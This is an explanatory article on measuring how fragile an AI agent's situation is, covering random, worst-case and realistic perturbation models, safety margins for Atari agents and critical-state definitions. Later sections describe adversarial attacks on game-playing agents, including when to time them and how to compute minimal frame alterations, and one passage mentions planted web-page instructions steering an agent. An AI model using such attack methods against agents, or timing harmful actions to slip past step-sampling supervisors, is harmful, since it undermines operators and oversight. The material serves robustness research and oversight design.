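# Random, adversarial and realistic errors as measures of how fragile an AI agent's situation is

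## What a fragile situation is, and three ways to disturb it

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal through a series of actions. Examples include a network that plays a video game, software that steers a car, and a language model that searches the web, runs code and sends email on someone's behalf. At most moments of a task, a wrong action does little harm because the agent has time to recover, but at a few moments it ruins the whole task. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) describes a self-driving car on a highway. The car can safely speed up a little or drift slightly to one side when no other vehicle is nearby, but it has to slow down at once when the vehicle in front brakes hard.

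Moments when an agent's choice of action greatly affects the outcome seem to be rare. In *CARL*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied a language-model agent that answers questions by searching the web. They took 294 moments from 70 tasks, had the agent choose its action again at each one, and then let it finish the task. The new choice made almost no difference to the final reward at more than half of the moments, but the reward varied widely at around 10%.

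It would be useful to know in advance which moments are dangerous, but it is hard to decide which wrong actions should count. In *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*, Spielberg and Azaria (2022) describe a car on a straight road with no traffic. Almost anything the driver does is harmless, but a sudden turn would put the car into a wall. Whether the car is in danger depends on how much weight that turn gets. It could count as one option among many, as the only one that matters because it is the worst, or as almost nothing because drivers rarely do it. Researchers have measured the fragility of agents in all three ways, and the results can differ enough to change which moments look dangerous.

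### States, policies and perturbations

The *state* of an agent (its situation) is everything that determines what can happen next at one moment of its task. In a video game, the state is the contents of the simulator's memory, which a researcher can save and reload. A language-model agent's state also includes the user's goal, g, and the whole trace so far, τ, which records the agent's reasoning, its actions and their results. In the notation of *When to Intervene?* (2026), the agent draws its next action from π(· | g, τ), where π is the agent's *policy*, usually a trained network.

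An agent's state also includes its tools and permissions. *SafetyDrift* (2026) describes the state by the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions so far can be undone. That gives 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 possible states, which is very coarse, but the first two entries can only rise, and any description of an agent needs this feature. Once an agent has read a password file, a request to a website that would have been harmless before could leak the password.

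A *perturbation* is a deliberate change that a tester makes in order to see what follows. There are several places to make it:

- the action, for instance by replacing the agent's move in a game with another move;
- the observation, such as a camera image with noise added;
- the activations, which are the numbers passing between the layers of a network;
- the reasoning text that a language model writes before it acts;
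- the response of a tool, for example a search that times out or a database that returns a wrong value.

Changing an agent's action bypasses its policy and affects the world directly, so the result shows how much error the world tolerates and how well the agent recovers. All other changes can do harm only through the policy. The agent may ignore a noisy image or retry a failed search, in which case the change does no harm. Two researchers who disturb the same state in different places are therefore measuring somewhat different things, even if they use the same name for them.

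### Three perturbation models

The expected loss L(s, d) from a perturbation d in state s is how much worse the task will turn out, on average, than if the agent had carried on undisturbed. *Fragility* is a summary of L(s, d) over many possible perturbations. It depends on both the state and the *perturbation model*, the rule that determines which perturbations count, how large or long they may be, and how much weight each gets.

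Under a *random model*, fragility is the average of L(s, d) when d comes from a fixed distribution, usually uniform, that does not depend on how the agent works or errs. This model is attractive partly because the tester needs no theory of the agent's mistakes. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) uses it to define true criticality, the expected drop in reward when an agent takes n random actions in a row. An earlier two-page paper, *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2023), prefers uniform choice to an adversary built from the agent's own policy, on the grounds that such an adversary would inherit the policy's blind spots.

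Under an *adversarial model*, fragility is the maximum of L(s, d) over an allowed set of perturbations. Finding the maximum takes a search, and a weak search will miss the worst perturbation and make the state look safer than it is. In *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026) study robot arms that learned by copying demonstrations. They train a second network to find the small change to the arm's action that most increases expected failure, and they use the size of that increase as the state's score.

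Under a *realistic-error model*, fragility is again an average, but over the errors that the agent or its surroundings produce in use, ideally weighted by how often they really occur. The most frequent case is usually no error, which counts in the average as a loss of zero. Spielberg and Azaria suggest a similar approach for their straight road, weighting each action by the probability that the agent will take it. The experiment by Shen and colleagues is also similar, since it takes substitute actions from the agent's own policy, but their score is a standard deviation, so it counts changes that improve the outcome as well as those that worsen it.

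The contrast between average and worst-case measures is older than the current work on agents. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines one kind of robustness for image classifiers as average accuracy over common corruptions such as blur, snow and fog, each weighted by its approximate frequency in the world. It contrasts this with accuracy under the worst small change that someone could tailor to the classifier. The realistic model is hard to carry out, even in the paper's own benchmark, which uses fifteen realistic types of corruption but by convention weights them equally in the final score, not by how often they occur.

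*AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of agents, gives the same pair of formulas for whole tasks, one for mean success over all the perturbations tried and one for success under the worst of them. The two can differ widely. If an agent faces ten perturbations on every task and fails under exactly one of them each time, its mean success is 90% and its worst-case success is zero.

### Ten actions in three states

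An invented example shows the disagreement. Suppose an agent has ten possible actions at every moment, and the right one loses nothing. In state A, each of the other nine loses 20 (say, an afternoon of rework). In states B and C, one action loses 100 (say, deleting a company's main database) and the other nine lose nothing. In B, the command that deletes the database looks nothing like the right command. In C, it looks almost the same as the right command, which deletes a disposable test copy with nearly the same name.

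The agent errs 5% of the time in A. It picks the ruinous action 0.1% of the time in B and 4% of the time in C.

| State | Agent's error rate | Uniform random choice | Worst case | Realistic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 18 | 20 | 1 |
| B | 0.1% | 10 | 100 | 0.1 |
| C | 4% | 10 | 100 | 4 |

A uniformly random choice in A goes wrong nine times in ten, so the expected loss is 0.9 × 20 = 18. In B and C it hits the ruinous action one time in ten, so the expected loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10. The worst case is the largest possible loss in each situation. Under realistic errors, the expected losses are 0.05 × 20 = 1 in A, 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 in B and 0.04 × 100 = 4 in C.

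Suppose that a human has time to supervise only one of these states. They would choose A based on the random model, either B or C (which tie) based on the worst case, and C based on realistic error.

If the agent's own mistakes are the only source of trouble, C is the right answer. A supervisor who catches every error there saves 4 per visit, against 1 in A and 0.1 in B. The random model is badly wrong here, because it makes A look nearly twice as fragile as C when A's average loss is only a quarter of C's. The answer changes if an outsider can influence the agent, for instance by planting instructions in a web page it reads. The 0.1% in B describes only the agent's ordinary mistakes, so it gives no protection against someone trying to cause that one action. B could then be as bad as C, and the worst-case column is the one to use.

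Two complications apply even without an attacker. First, the figures are per visit, so an agent that passes through B a hundred times for every visit to C loses more in B overall (10 against 4). Second, the realistic column is the hardest to fill in. A tester who ran state B a hundred times would have about a 90% chance of seeing no ruinous action, and could easily conclude that B carried no such risk.

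A similar gap between the random model and the others appears in research on robot arms. Ciftci and colleagues plotted several measures along one demonstration in which a simulated arm picks up a hammer and drives in a nail. Their worst-case score peaked while the gripper was lining up over the handle, before it had touched anything, because a small error there makes the arm drop the hammer. Two rival measures, which cover the whole range of possible actions, missed that phase and peaked during contact. One plot is weak evidence, and the judgement that alignment is the critical phase rests partly on common sense. Still, Ciftci and colleagues explain the result as the invented example would suggest, by distinguishing sensitivity to arbitrary actions from vulnerability to the small errors a trained arm might make.

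### How much disturbance to allow

Every perturbation model needs a *budget*, a limit on how much perturbation is allowed. It may cap the number of steps, the size of a change, or the number of attempts an attacker gets. The choice of budget can matter as much as the choice of model.

A random score is close to meaningless without the number of random steps it covers. Suppose every step has the same ten actions as state B, and the ruinous one ends the task. One random step hits it 10% of the time. Sixteen random steps all miss it with probability 0.9 to the power 16, or about 19%, so the random score rises from 10 to 81. The worst-case score stays at 100, because an adversary needs only one step. With realistic errors, sixteen steps like B lead to ruin 1.6% of the time, and sixteen steps like C 48% of the time.

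Limiting the size of the error works differently. B and C both had worst-case scores of 100 when the adversary could pick any of the ten actions. If it can only nudge the agent toward actions that resemble the right one, it can reach the ruinous action in C but not in B, so C still scores 100 and B scores 0. A small size budget therefore makes the adversarial model somewhat more realistic. Ciftci and colleagues intend their budget to match the size of the small errors that a trained arm might make. But they allow changes of 0.20 per axis in the hammer task and 0.005 in their three other simulated tasks, on a scale from −1 to 1. Because the budgets differ fortyfold, a high score in the hammer task does not mean the same thing as a high score in the others.

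For agents that use tools, the budget is often a rate. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) sets a probability that any given tool call will fail, from 5–10% in its light profile to 25–30% in its heavy one. If failures are independent, even a 5% rate means that about 64% of tasks with twenty calls will have at least one failed call.

### Fragile states and unreliable agents

A state's fragility depends on how much harm an error does there, not on how reliable the agent is. In the example, a single error in B does five times as much harm as one in A, but a test that counts errors would flag A because the agent errs there fifty times as often.

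Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, treat reliability as a property of the agent across many tasks. They ask whether it behaves the same way on repeated runs, withstands faults and rewordings, estimates its own chances of success accurately, and keeps the damage small when it fails. They chose not to cover deliberate attacks. They measure damage by multiplying the probability of a violation by its expected severity, as in the realistic column of the table. They keep the result out of the overall score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would look fine in an average. Measuring fragility is one way to find the situations that make up that 1%.

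The two ideas are not fully separate, because L(s, d) compares a disturbed agent with the same agent undisturbed. Spielberg and Azaria point out that a chance at a three-point shot is less critical for a novice basketball player, who will probably miss anyway, than for a professional. Grushin and colleagues note that when an agent's own bad policy is about to destroy it, random actions can hardly make things worse, so the measured criticality is low. A low score can therefore mean either that the state is forgiving or that the agent is already failing, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

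### What the measure is for

The most common use of a fragility measure is deciding when to call a human. People cannot review everything an agent does, and when a system asks them to, they stop reading. Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, a programming agent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) argue in *SAFETY SENTRY* that routine interruptions train users to approve even the most important alerts without checking them. A good measure of fragility would reduce the number of alerts, probably by a lot. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classed only 0.8% of actions as irreversible. Irreversibility is a rough proxy for fragility, though, since an email to a customer cannot be unsent but most such emails do no harm.

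Debugging starts with a run that has already failed and may have thousands of steps. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, warns that the step where the harm occurred is usually the wrong one to blame, because the agent committed itself earlier. A more dependable method, used in *ReplayRCA* (2026), is to restore the failed run to the state before a chosen step, substitute a different action, and let the same agent continue several times. As a control, *ReplayRCA* also replays the agent's original action, since a second attempt may succeed by luck.

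Fragility also matters when deciding whether to deploy an agent at all. A car maker may report a million miles without an accident, but a passenger cannot learn from that figure which situations the car still cannot handle. Huang and colleagues propose showing people the states that a policy treats as critical and what it does in them. They tested a version of this with 72 participants and the video game Pong, using hand-constructed sets of critical states. Participants who saw a wrong action in a critical state trusted the policy much less. Trust ratings did not fall significantly when the set left out a state that should have been there.

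## Atari agents made to act at random

Grushin and colleagues worked out the random model in detail on two Atari games. In Pong, a simple version of table tennis, the agent moves a paddle and wins or loses one point per rally. In Beamrider, it pilots a ship, shoots at enemy ships and tries not to lose its own. The researchers wanted to give a human supervisor an easily understood number, namely how many random moves the agent could make from the current moment before it would probably lose more than the supervisor will accept. They defined an accurate but slow measure called true criticality, chose a faster substitute, and worked out how far to trust the substitute.

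### True criticality

Take an agent with policy π at time step t. Let π′ be a policy that matches π except at the next n steps, where it picks uniformly at random from all the available actions. True criticality is the difference in expected reward between the two:

c(t, n; π) = E[R | π] − E[R | π′], where R = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor of 0.99 that makes later rewards count slightly less. The result is in the game's own units, so in Pong a true criticality of 0.5 means that the n random moves leave the agent about half a point worse off on average. A random move can match the one the agent would have made anyway, so n random moves usually contain fewer than n mistakes.

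An exact calculation would have to cover every possible sequence of moves. With six actions to choose from, there are about 2.8 trillion sequences of 16 moves. Grushin and colleagues estimate the average from a sample instead:

1. Play the game normally up to step t and save the simulator's state.
2. Let the agent play on for 459 steps and add up the discounted rewards.
3. Restore the saved state, replace the next n moves with random ones, let the agent play the rest of the 459 steps, and add up the rewards again.
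4. Repeat step 3 with new random moves, then subtract the average total from the total in step 2.

The limit of 459 steps comes from the discount factor, because 0.99 to the power 459 is about 0.01. If rewards arrive steadily, everything after that point would change the result by only 1%. The repeats continue, with a minimum of ten, until the average is 95% likely to be within 0.2 of its true value. This takes about 96 repeats if the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, and about four times as many if it is 2. The number of repeats needed doesn't depend on the number of possible sequences, so the method still works for 32 random moves.

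The procedure requires an environment where the same moves always lead to the same result and a simulator that can save its state. If only one of these conditions fails, there is a workaround. In a game of chance, a tester can repeat step 2 as well and average the results. If the simulator can't save its state, the tester can replay the game from the beginning. If both conditions fail, as with a car on a public road, the method does not work.

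### From a quick proxy to a safety margin

Simulating hundreds of futures is far too slow during live play. A *proxy criticality* is any number that a computer can calculate immediately from the agent's observations and that tends to rise with true criticality. Grushin and colleagues' proxy is the gap between the highest and lowest ratings the agent gives its possible actions. Lin, Hong and colleagues had proposed a version of it in 2017 for deciding when to attack game-playing agents.

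For an agent trained with the APE-X algorithm, the proxy is the highest *Q value* minus the lowest, where an action's Q value is an estimate of the total future reward if the agent takes that action. For an agent trained with A3C, which assigns a probability to each action, the proxy is the log of the highest probability minus the log of the lowest, so a difference of 5 means the agent is about 150 times as likely to choose its most probable action as its least probable one.

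To connect the proxy to true criticality, they ran 1,000 episodes for each pair of game and agent and picked one moment from each episode. They picked half of the moments at random and the other half to spread the proxy values out evenly, since nearly all moments in ordinary play have low values. At each moment they estimated true criticality for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random moves. All of this took about a week on one machine.

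The proxy predicted true criticality poorly. With four or fewer random moves in Beamrider, many moments with the highest proxy values had a true criticality of about zero. The paper therefore uses the proxy to set an upper bound on true criticality. For each number of random moves n, it smooths the data points and finds, at every proxy value, the level that 95% of true criticalities stay below. It then raises any dips in the resulting curve, so that a higher proxy value never gives a lower bound.

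The *safety margin* is then the largest n for which the bound stays within a chosen tolerance at n and at every smaller value. Suppose that at the current proxy value the bounds for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random moves are 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.5, 3 and 5. The margin is 4 for a supervisor who will accept a loss of 1, and 2 for one who will accept only 0.5. During play, the computer only has to look up the margin in a table.

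The bounds worked well on moments that were not used to set them. True criticality should exceed the bound 5% of the time. Across all 24 combinations of game, agent and n, it did so between 0% and 7% of the time, with 200 test moments for each pair of game and agent. The table does not cover the most extreme moments, because Grushin and colleagues dropped the 5% of data points with the highest proxy values, which were too few to give reliable curves.

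The safety margin bounds the average loss over many random sequences, so a single sequence can lose much more. In state B of the invented example, one action in ten deletes the company's database, a loss of 100. If the next step carries the same risk, a tolerance of 20 gives a safety margin of two random moves, yet those two moves have a 19% chance of deleting the database.

### The last steps before a loss

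A useful margin should shrink when the agent is about to lose. Grushin and colleagues checked this in 100 episodes of Beamrider. They could not do the same in Pong, where the agents were so good that they rarely lost a point. These are the average margins shortly before the ship's destruction, next to the average over whole episodes:

| Agent | Tolerated loss | 4 steps before | 2 steps before | 1 step before | Whole episode |
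|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE-X | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| APE-X | 1.0 | 4.50 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 4.72 |
| A3C | 0.5 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 3.09 |
| A3C | 1.0 | 3.42 | 4.00 | 2.48 | 9.20 |

Four steps before the end, or less than a second of play, the A3C agent's margins were already well below normal. The APE-X agent's margins were still close to normal then and dropped only in the last two steps.

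In the best-known result, the proxy at the step just before a loss was among the highest 5% of all proxy values in 47% of cases for the A3C agent and 22% for the APE-X agent. Both figures would be about 5% if the proxy were unrelated to losing. Grushin and colleagues conclude that supervising just 5% of decisions could prevent almost half of the A3C agent's losses.

That doesn't follow yet, because nobody intervened in any of these games. One step before the ship is destroyed, it may be too late to save it, and a human could not react in time anyway. An earlier warning would help, but the 47% figure applies only to the last step. In an episode of 4,000 steps, the top 5% is 200 flagged steps, and at most one of those is the step before the loss. Flagged steps probably come in clusters, so a supervisor might see far fewer than 200 separate alerts, but most would still be false alarms. The figure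 for APE-X was 22%, even though both agents had reached about the same score in training, so the 47% may not hold for other agents.

The 47% figure also comes entirely from the proxy, which is the gap between the agent's own ratings of its best and worst actions, so it provides very little information about random moves. Safety margins never increase as the proxy increases, so ranking moments by margin gives the same order as ranking them by proxy, apart from ties. One could get the same figure without simulating any random moves. The simulations do make it possible to convert a proxy value, such as 3, into a number of moves and an amount of reward.

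### When the agent's own move is the fatal one

True criticality can even be negative when an agent is already failing. Suppose an agent is about to fly into an enemy shot, after which it would earn nothing more. A random move would dodge the shot half the time, and the agent would then earn 10. The expected reward is 0 if the agent carries on and 5 if it moves at random, so true criticality is −5. By this measure the situation is very safe, even though the agent is about to be destroyed.

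Grushin and colleagues rely on the proxy to get around the problem. They argue that an agent makes a fatal move because the same move worked in similar situations. The choice of move mattered there too, so the agent learned to rate its best and worst actions far apart, and it will do so again here. Their evidence is the 47% and 22% figures. The supervisor therefore gets a warning only because the proxy differs from the quantity it is supposed to track. This is awkward for a framework whose main selling point is a ground truth, and they list a better definition as future work.

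One fix is to compare random moves with the best possible play. In the example, a perfect player dodges the shot and earns 10, so criticality becomes 10 − 5 = 5, and the alarm goes off. Grushin and colleagues rejected this as impractical, because finding the best possible play can be as hard as solving the game.

A hand-written expert may be good enough, where one exists. *Apprentice* (2026), which trains agents on nine games with the help of such experts, measures what it calls *slack*, the largest number of consecutive wrong actions after which the expert can still take over and survive for a fixed time. Slack resembles a safety margin, but the expert plays the rest of the game, so slack does not depend on the learner's weaknesses. A state from which even the expert can't survive gets no extra weight in training.

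A supervisor would want to know about such hopeless states, or preferably about the states that lead to them. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes the two, calling a state critical if some but not all of the available actions are too risky, and dangerous if all of them are. True criticality tends to be low in a dangerous state, so the time to call a human is while the state is still critical.

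### Random moves or the worst moves

Random moves can reveal dangers that the agent's worst-rated moves miss, although the worst moves would be the natural choice for a safety measure. Grushin and colleagues raised this objection about blind spots in their two-page paper and make it more concrete in the longer one, where they point out that the action the agent rates worst may be harmless. Suppose that moving left is safe and staying still is fatal, but the agent wrongly rates moving left as the worst option. An adversary that relies on this rating moves left, nothing happens, and the state looks safe. Random moves would sometimes include staying still and would reveal the danger.

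This is a good argument against using the agent's own ratings to pick the worst action, but it doesn't apply to finding the worst action by simulation. A tester can restore the saved state, try each action in turn and see which loses the most. For a single move (n = 1) in a deterministic game with six actions, finding the true worst case this way takes six runs, fewer than the minimum of ten that Grushin and colleagues used for the random average.

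For longer sequences, the computation needed for a full search becomes a serious problem. The number of sequences of n moves is the number of actions to the power n, so six actions give 1,296 sequences of four moves and about 1.7 million of eight. A sample of these is enough to estimate an average, but any sample can miss the worst sequence. The computation required is a better reason to use random moves than the agent's faulty ratings are.

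A tester can search for the worst sequence of errors without trying every one. On a real robot arm, Ciftci and colleagues trained their adversarial network with only 50 attempts at stacking cubes and 150 at hanging a roll of tape on a hook. *Apprentice* uses a cruder method that reverses whatever the expert would do, for example by not pressing a key the expert would press. Either method can miss the worst sequence. More repeats reliably bring an average over random errors closer to its true value, but that average measures a milder effect than the worst case.

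The method also still depends indirectly on the agent's ratings, because the proxy is the gap between the agent's highest and lowest ratings of its possible actions. The 95% bound limits the damage from misleading ratings. If the proxy is often low at dangerous moments, the bound rises at low proxy values and the safety margins there shrink. The supervisor then gets too many warnings, including some at safe moments.

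Uniform random moves tend to cancel out, so they understate the harm from a persistent fault. A paddle that moves up or down at random for 16 steps typically ends up about four steps from where it started, while a paddle with a stuck control ends up 16 steps away. The score also depends on which actions are listed as possible moves. State B scores 10 for one random move. Adding ten actions that do nothing would lower its score to 5, though the state would be just as dangerous. A language-model agent can write any text as its next action, so there is no natural list to draw from.

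### Sixteen random moves and thirty-two

In Pong, more random moves did not always do more harm. For the APE-X agent, the 95% bound for 32 random moves was almost always lower than the bound for 16. Grushin and colleagues found that the agent sometimes kept playing badly after the random moves stopped and lost a second point. In some cases this second loss was more likely after 16 random moves than after 32, which they do not explain.

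Some of the loss in these cases came from the agent's failure to recover from the random moves, not directly from the moves themselves. Random play can take an agent into positions it rarely encountered in training, where its policy may be poor. A different agent could have had a much higher safety margin in the same position.

Gaps in the tested values of n are risky when the bounds don't always rise with the number of random moves. Suppose three random moves would exceed the tolerance but one, two or four would not. The correct safety margin is 2, since the margin has to hold for every smaller number. But Grushin and colleagues tested only powers of two, so their table would give 4. They recommend testing every number from 1 to 32 in such cases, which takes more computing time. In Beamrider, the bounds always rose with the number of random moves.

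### Other definitions of a critical state

The idea that some states matter more than others started out as a way to speed up learning. Spielberg and Azaria (2019), in *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning*, define a state's criticality as proportional to the variance of the optimal Q values across actions. In practice, a human trainer or a rule of thumb supplies the criticality values. In one of their test games, the agent fires a single bullet at a moving target, so criticality is 1 in every state before the shot and 0 in every state after it. An agent given these values reached an average score of zero after about 100 games, while ordinary Q-learning took about 1,400.

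Variance works less well as a measure of danger, as Grushin and colleagues show with an example of two states, each with 21 actions. In the first state, the agent's chosen action earns 100 and the other 20 all earn −100. In the second, the rewards are evenly spaced from −100 to 100, and the agent again chooses the action that earns 100. Any other action lowers the reward by 200 in the first state, while a random action lowers it by 100 on average in the second. Yet the variance is about 1,814 in the first state and 3,667 in the second, so it wrongly ranks the second as more dangerous. Variance is lower in the first state because nearly all the actions earn the same reward. The worst-case measure can't separate the two states either, since the worst action lowers the reward by 200 in both.

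Huang and colleagues came closer to true criticality. One of their definitions is the highest Q value in a state minus the average Q value over all actions. If the agent always picks its highest-rated action and its Q values are accurate, this difference equals the true criticality of one random move. Grushin and colleagues extended the measure to several moves and used simulation in place of the agent's own estimates.

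The other definition from Huang and colleagues uses *entropy*, a measure of how evenly an agent spreads its probability over actions. They call a state critical when entropy is low, meaning the agent strongly prefers a few actions. This makes sense for their agents, which they trained to act as randomly as possible wherever this lost them little reward. Many other agents put nearly all their probability on one action in every state, so every state would count as critical for them.

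Shen and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their web-searching agent, where entropy was higher in the critical states. The effect was moderate, with a critical state having higher entropy than a non-critical one in roughly 71% of comparisons. The two results don't really conflict, because Shen and colleagues draw alternative actions from the agent's own policy. If a driving agent always brakes when the car in front brakes, they would give that state a score of zero, since every action they drew would be braking again. Huang and colleagues would call the same state highly critical.

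More recent work also tends to consider only actions the agent might take. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) calls a state routine if every action with a non-zero probability leads to the same distribution of outcomes, and critical otherwise. *DiVeR* (2026) samples several candidate actions from a robot's policy and treats disagreement among their internal representations as a sign of a critical moment. These definitions suit training, where the most useful states are those in which the agent still makes both good and bad choices. They are less suited to catching rare disasters like the one in state B, which a handful of samples will almost always miss.

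Another weakness of any proxy built on an agent's Q values is that those values can stop distinguishing good moves from bad ones as training continues. *The Evolution of Criticality in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Karpenahalli Ramakrishna, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) tracked the variance of Q values in agents trained to cross a maze through a narrow gap between two cliffs. With a standard exploration schedule, the variance at the gap rose early in training and later faded, even though the gap was just as narrow and the agents performed as well as ever. The same thing happened in a highway driving simulator, in all four hand-built dangerous traffic situations.

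A schedule that adjusted exploration to the agent's recent performance largely prevented this in the maze. Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues credit the more varied experience it gave the agents. That explanation is tentative, because they trained only five agents per schedule in each environment, and the agents that kept the distinction had chosen the fatal moves less often. The finding still matters for safety margins, because the proxy for APE-X is also a spread of Q values. A developer who keeps training an agent would have to rebuild the table of margins after each round of training, or risk relying on a proxy that no longer rises at dangerous moments. Further training should affect simulated true criticality less, because it depends on what happens in the game and not on the agent's estimates.

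Ciftci and colleagues used several of these measures to train robot policies to concentrate on the states that each measure rated as critical. Across four simulated tasks, their own worst-case measure gave an average success rate of 61.5%, compared with 49.2% for the variance of Q values and 46.0% for the best-minus-average measure from Huang and colleagues. Giving every state equal weight gave 48.5%, so the two older measures improved on equal weighting little, if at all.

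This result does not show that random moves are a worse measure in general. The older measures need accurate Q values for every possible action, while the worst-case measure needs them only near the action in the demonstration, so part of the gap may come from poor estimates. Ciftci and colleagues did not test true criticality by simulation. They were also training robot arms, whose errors are mostly small deviations from the right movement. An Atari agent chooses among a few distinct moves, so a wrong choice can differ from the right one as much as the controls allow.

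## Game-playing agents under attack and under ordinary disturbance

A tester can also change what an agent sees or whom it plays against, without altering its moves. Atari agents trained to withstand the most harmful tiny changes to their screens failed badly when the picture got brighter, while normally trained agents coped. Go programs far stronger than any human, with years of everyday play behind them, lost nearly every game to a weak opponent trained specifically to beat them. In both cases, preparation for one kind of condition, worst-case or everyday, gave false assurance about the other.

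### Choosing the moment to attack

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly to a human, to make a neural network give a wrong answer. Early attacks on game-playing agents altered every frame. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) pointed out that most of these alterations are unnecessary. In Pong, altering a frame does no harm while the ball is far from the paddle, but it can make the agent miss once the ball is close.

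Their attacker waits until the gap between the agent's strongest and weakest action preferences reaches a chosen threshold, then alters the frame so that the agent picks the action it normally ranks lowest. Across five Atari games, attacking an average of 25% of the steps lowered the score as much as attacking all of them. Grushin and colleagues later adapted the preference gap as their proxy.

In *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) needed to disturb far fewer than a quarter of all steps because they predicted the consequences of an attack instead of relying on the agent's preferences. At each step, their attacker considers every sequence of wrong actions over the next few steps and uses a learned model of the game to predict where each one leads. In the driving simulator TORCS, the attacker measures damage by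 how far the car ends up from the middle of the road. In one example, no sequence would do much harm at step 36, so the attacker waited. At step 64, one sequence would put the car in danger by step 67, so it attacked. One disturbed step was enough in TORCS, and two in Pong and Breakout.

Fragility is probably concentrated in a few states, but a successful one-step attack shows only that the episode contains at least one very fragile moment, not that the other moments are safe. A better test keeps the number of attacks roughly the same and varies their timing. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) did this in Pong by altering either every tenth frame (about 125 per episode) or only the frames in which the agent expected a high future reward (about 120 per episode), and the second attack did much more harm.

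Even this comparison is flawed, because frames with a high expected reward probably come in runs, whereas an attack on every tenth frame never disturbs two consecutive frames. A paddle may recover from one wrong move but not from ten. Kos and Song could have separated the effect of timing from the effect of disturbing several frames in a row by attacking runs of frames at random times, but they didn't. They did find that computing an alteration once and holding it for ten frames was as harmful as computing a new one for every frame, so a disturbance doesn't have to be tailored to each frame to be effective.

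Researchers also disagree about which moments to attack. Kos and Song chose moments of high expected reward, when the agent is about to score. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) instead attacks when expected reward is low, for example when a running robot is about to fall. *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness* (2019) let a trained adversary choose its own moments. The adversary removed nearly all the reward with only seven to nine alterations per episode, most of them in the first few steps. It may have attacked early because, if a failure ends the episode, an earlier failure loses more reward.

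Expected reward measures how well the agent is doing rather than how much its next action matters, so either rule can work in one task and fail in another. Whichever rule is best, attacks need only a few steps, so a supervisor who checks a sample of steps can easily miss them. Checking a random 10% of steps would miss a one-step attack 90% of the time.

### Optimised and ordinary changes to the screen

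An attacker's carefully computed changes to what an agent sees may be no worse than those caused by a poor camera or a bad video link. Korkmaz tested this on five Atari games in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023).

The optimised attack takes each frame s and searches for the closest altered frame ŝ that changes the agent's highest-rated action:

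minimise ‖ŝ − s‖ subject to argmaxₐ Q(ŝ, a) ≠ argmaxₐ Q(s, a)

This requires access to the agent's network and a new search for every frame. The ordinary changes require neither, because they alter every frame in the same way. Korkmaz used six of them:

- brightness and contrast, which multiply every pixel value by α and add β;
- blur;
- rotation by 1.4 to 5 degrees;
- a shift of one or two pixels in either direction;
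- a slight change of perspective;
- the blocky artefacts that image compression leaves behind.

The harm from each change is its *impact*, the share of the achievable score that the agent loses:

impact = (normal score − disturbed score) / (normal score − minimum score)

An impact of 0 means no harm, and 1 means that the agent did as badly as possible. Korkmaz measured how visible a change is using LPIPS, which feeds the original and changed images through an image-recognition network and adds up the weighted differences between their activations at several layers. The resulting distance is 0 for identical images and tends to match human judgements of similarity.

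| Game | Impact of optimised attack | Visual distance | Impact of brightness and contrast | Visual distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| JamesBond | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| Pong | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Riverraid | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| TimePilot | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.10 |

In JamesBond, the change in brightness and contrast did twice as much harm as the optimised attack and was much less visible. In the other four games, the two did about the same harm, given the variation across ten runs. Even the JamesBond figure of 0.45 is uncertain, with a standard error of 0.23. The table is therefore good evidence that ordinary changes can be as harmful as optimised ones, but weak evidence that they are usually worse.

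This worst-case attack can do less harm than a change in brightness because it looks for the smallest change that switches the agent's action, regardless of how much worse the new action is. The new action might be almost as good as the old one. In Pong it might even be the same move, since Kos and Song note that the game's six actions have only three distinct effects. An attack that found the most harmful change in a set that included brightness changes would, by definition, do at least as much harm as any of them.

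### Agents trained to resist attacks

*Adversarial training* tries to make an agent robust by exposing it to attacks, or by penalising its vulnerability to them, while it learns. Korkmaz tested two versions. SA-DDQN adds a penalty if a small change to the frame could make another action look better than the agent's preferred one. RADIAL calculates how much each action's rating could shift under such changes, and penalises the agent if a worse action could be rated above a better one.

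With the same settings as before, nearly every agent's performance collapsed in the two games tested, BankHeist and Pong, however the agent had been trained. Impacts were between 0.8 and 1, except that blur in BankHeist had an impact of 0.003 on the adversarially trained SA-DDQN agent, compared with 0.98 on the normally trained one.

These settings were mostly too harsh to tell the agents apart, so Korkmaz also varied the strength of each change. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness had an impact close to 1 on the adversarially trained agent and almost none on the normal one. Korkmaz reports that adversarially trained agents were also less robust across a wide range of contrast, rotation and compression settings. The claim that adversarial training made agents worse at handling ordinary changes is based on these tests, not on the results at the original settings.

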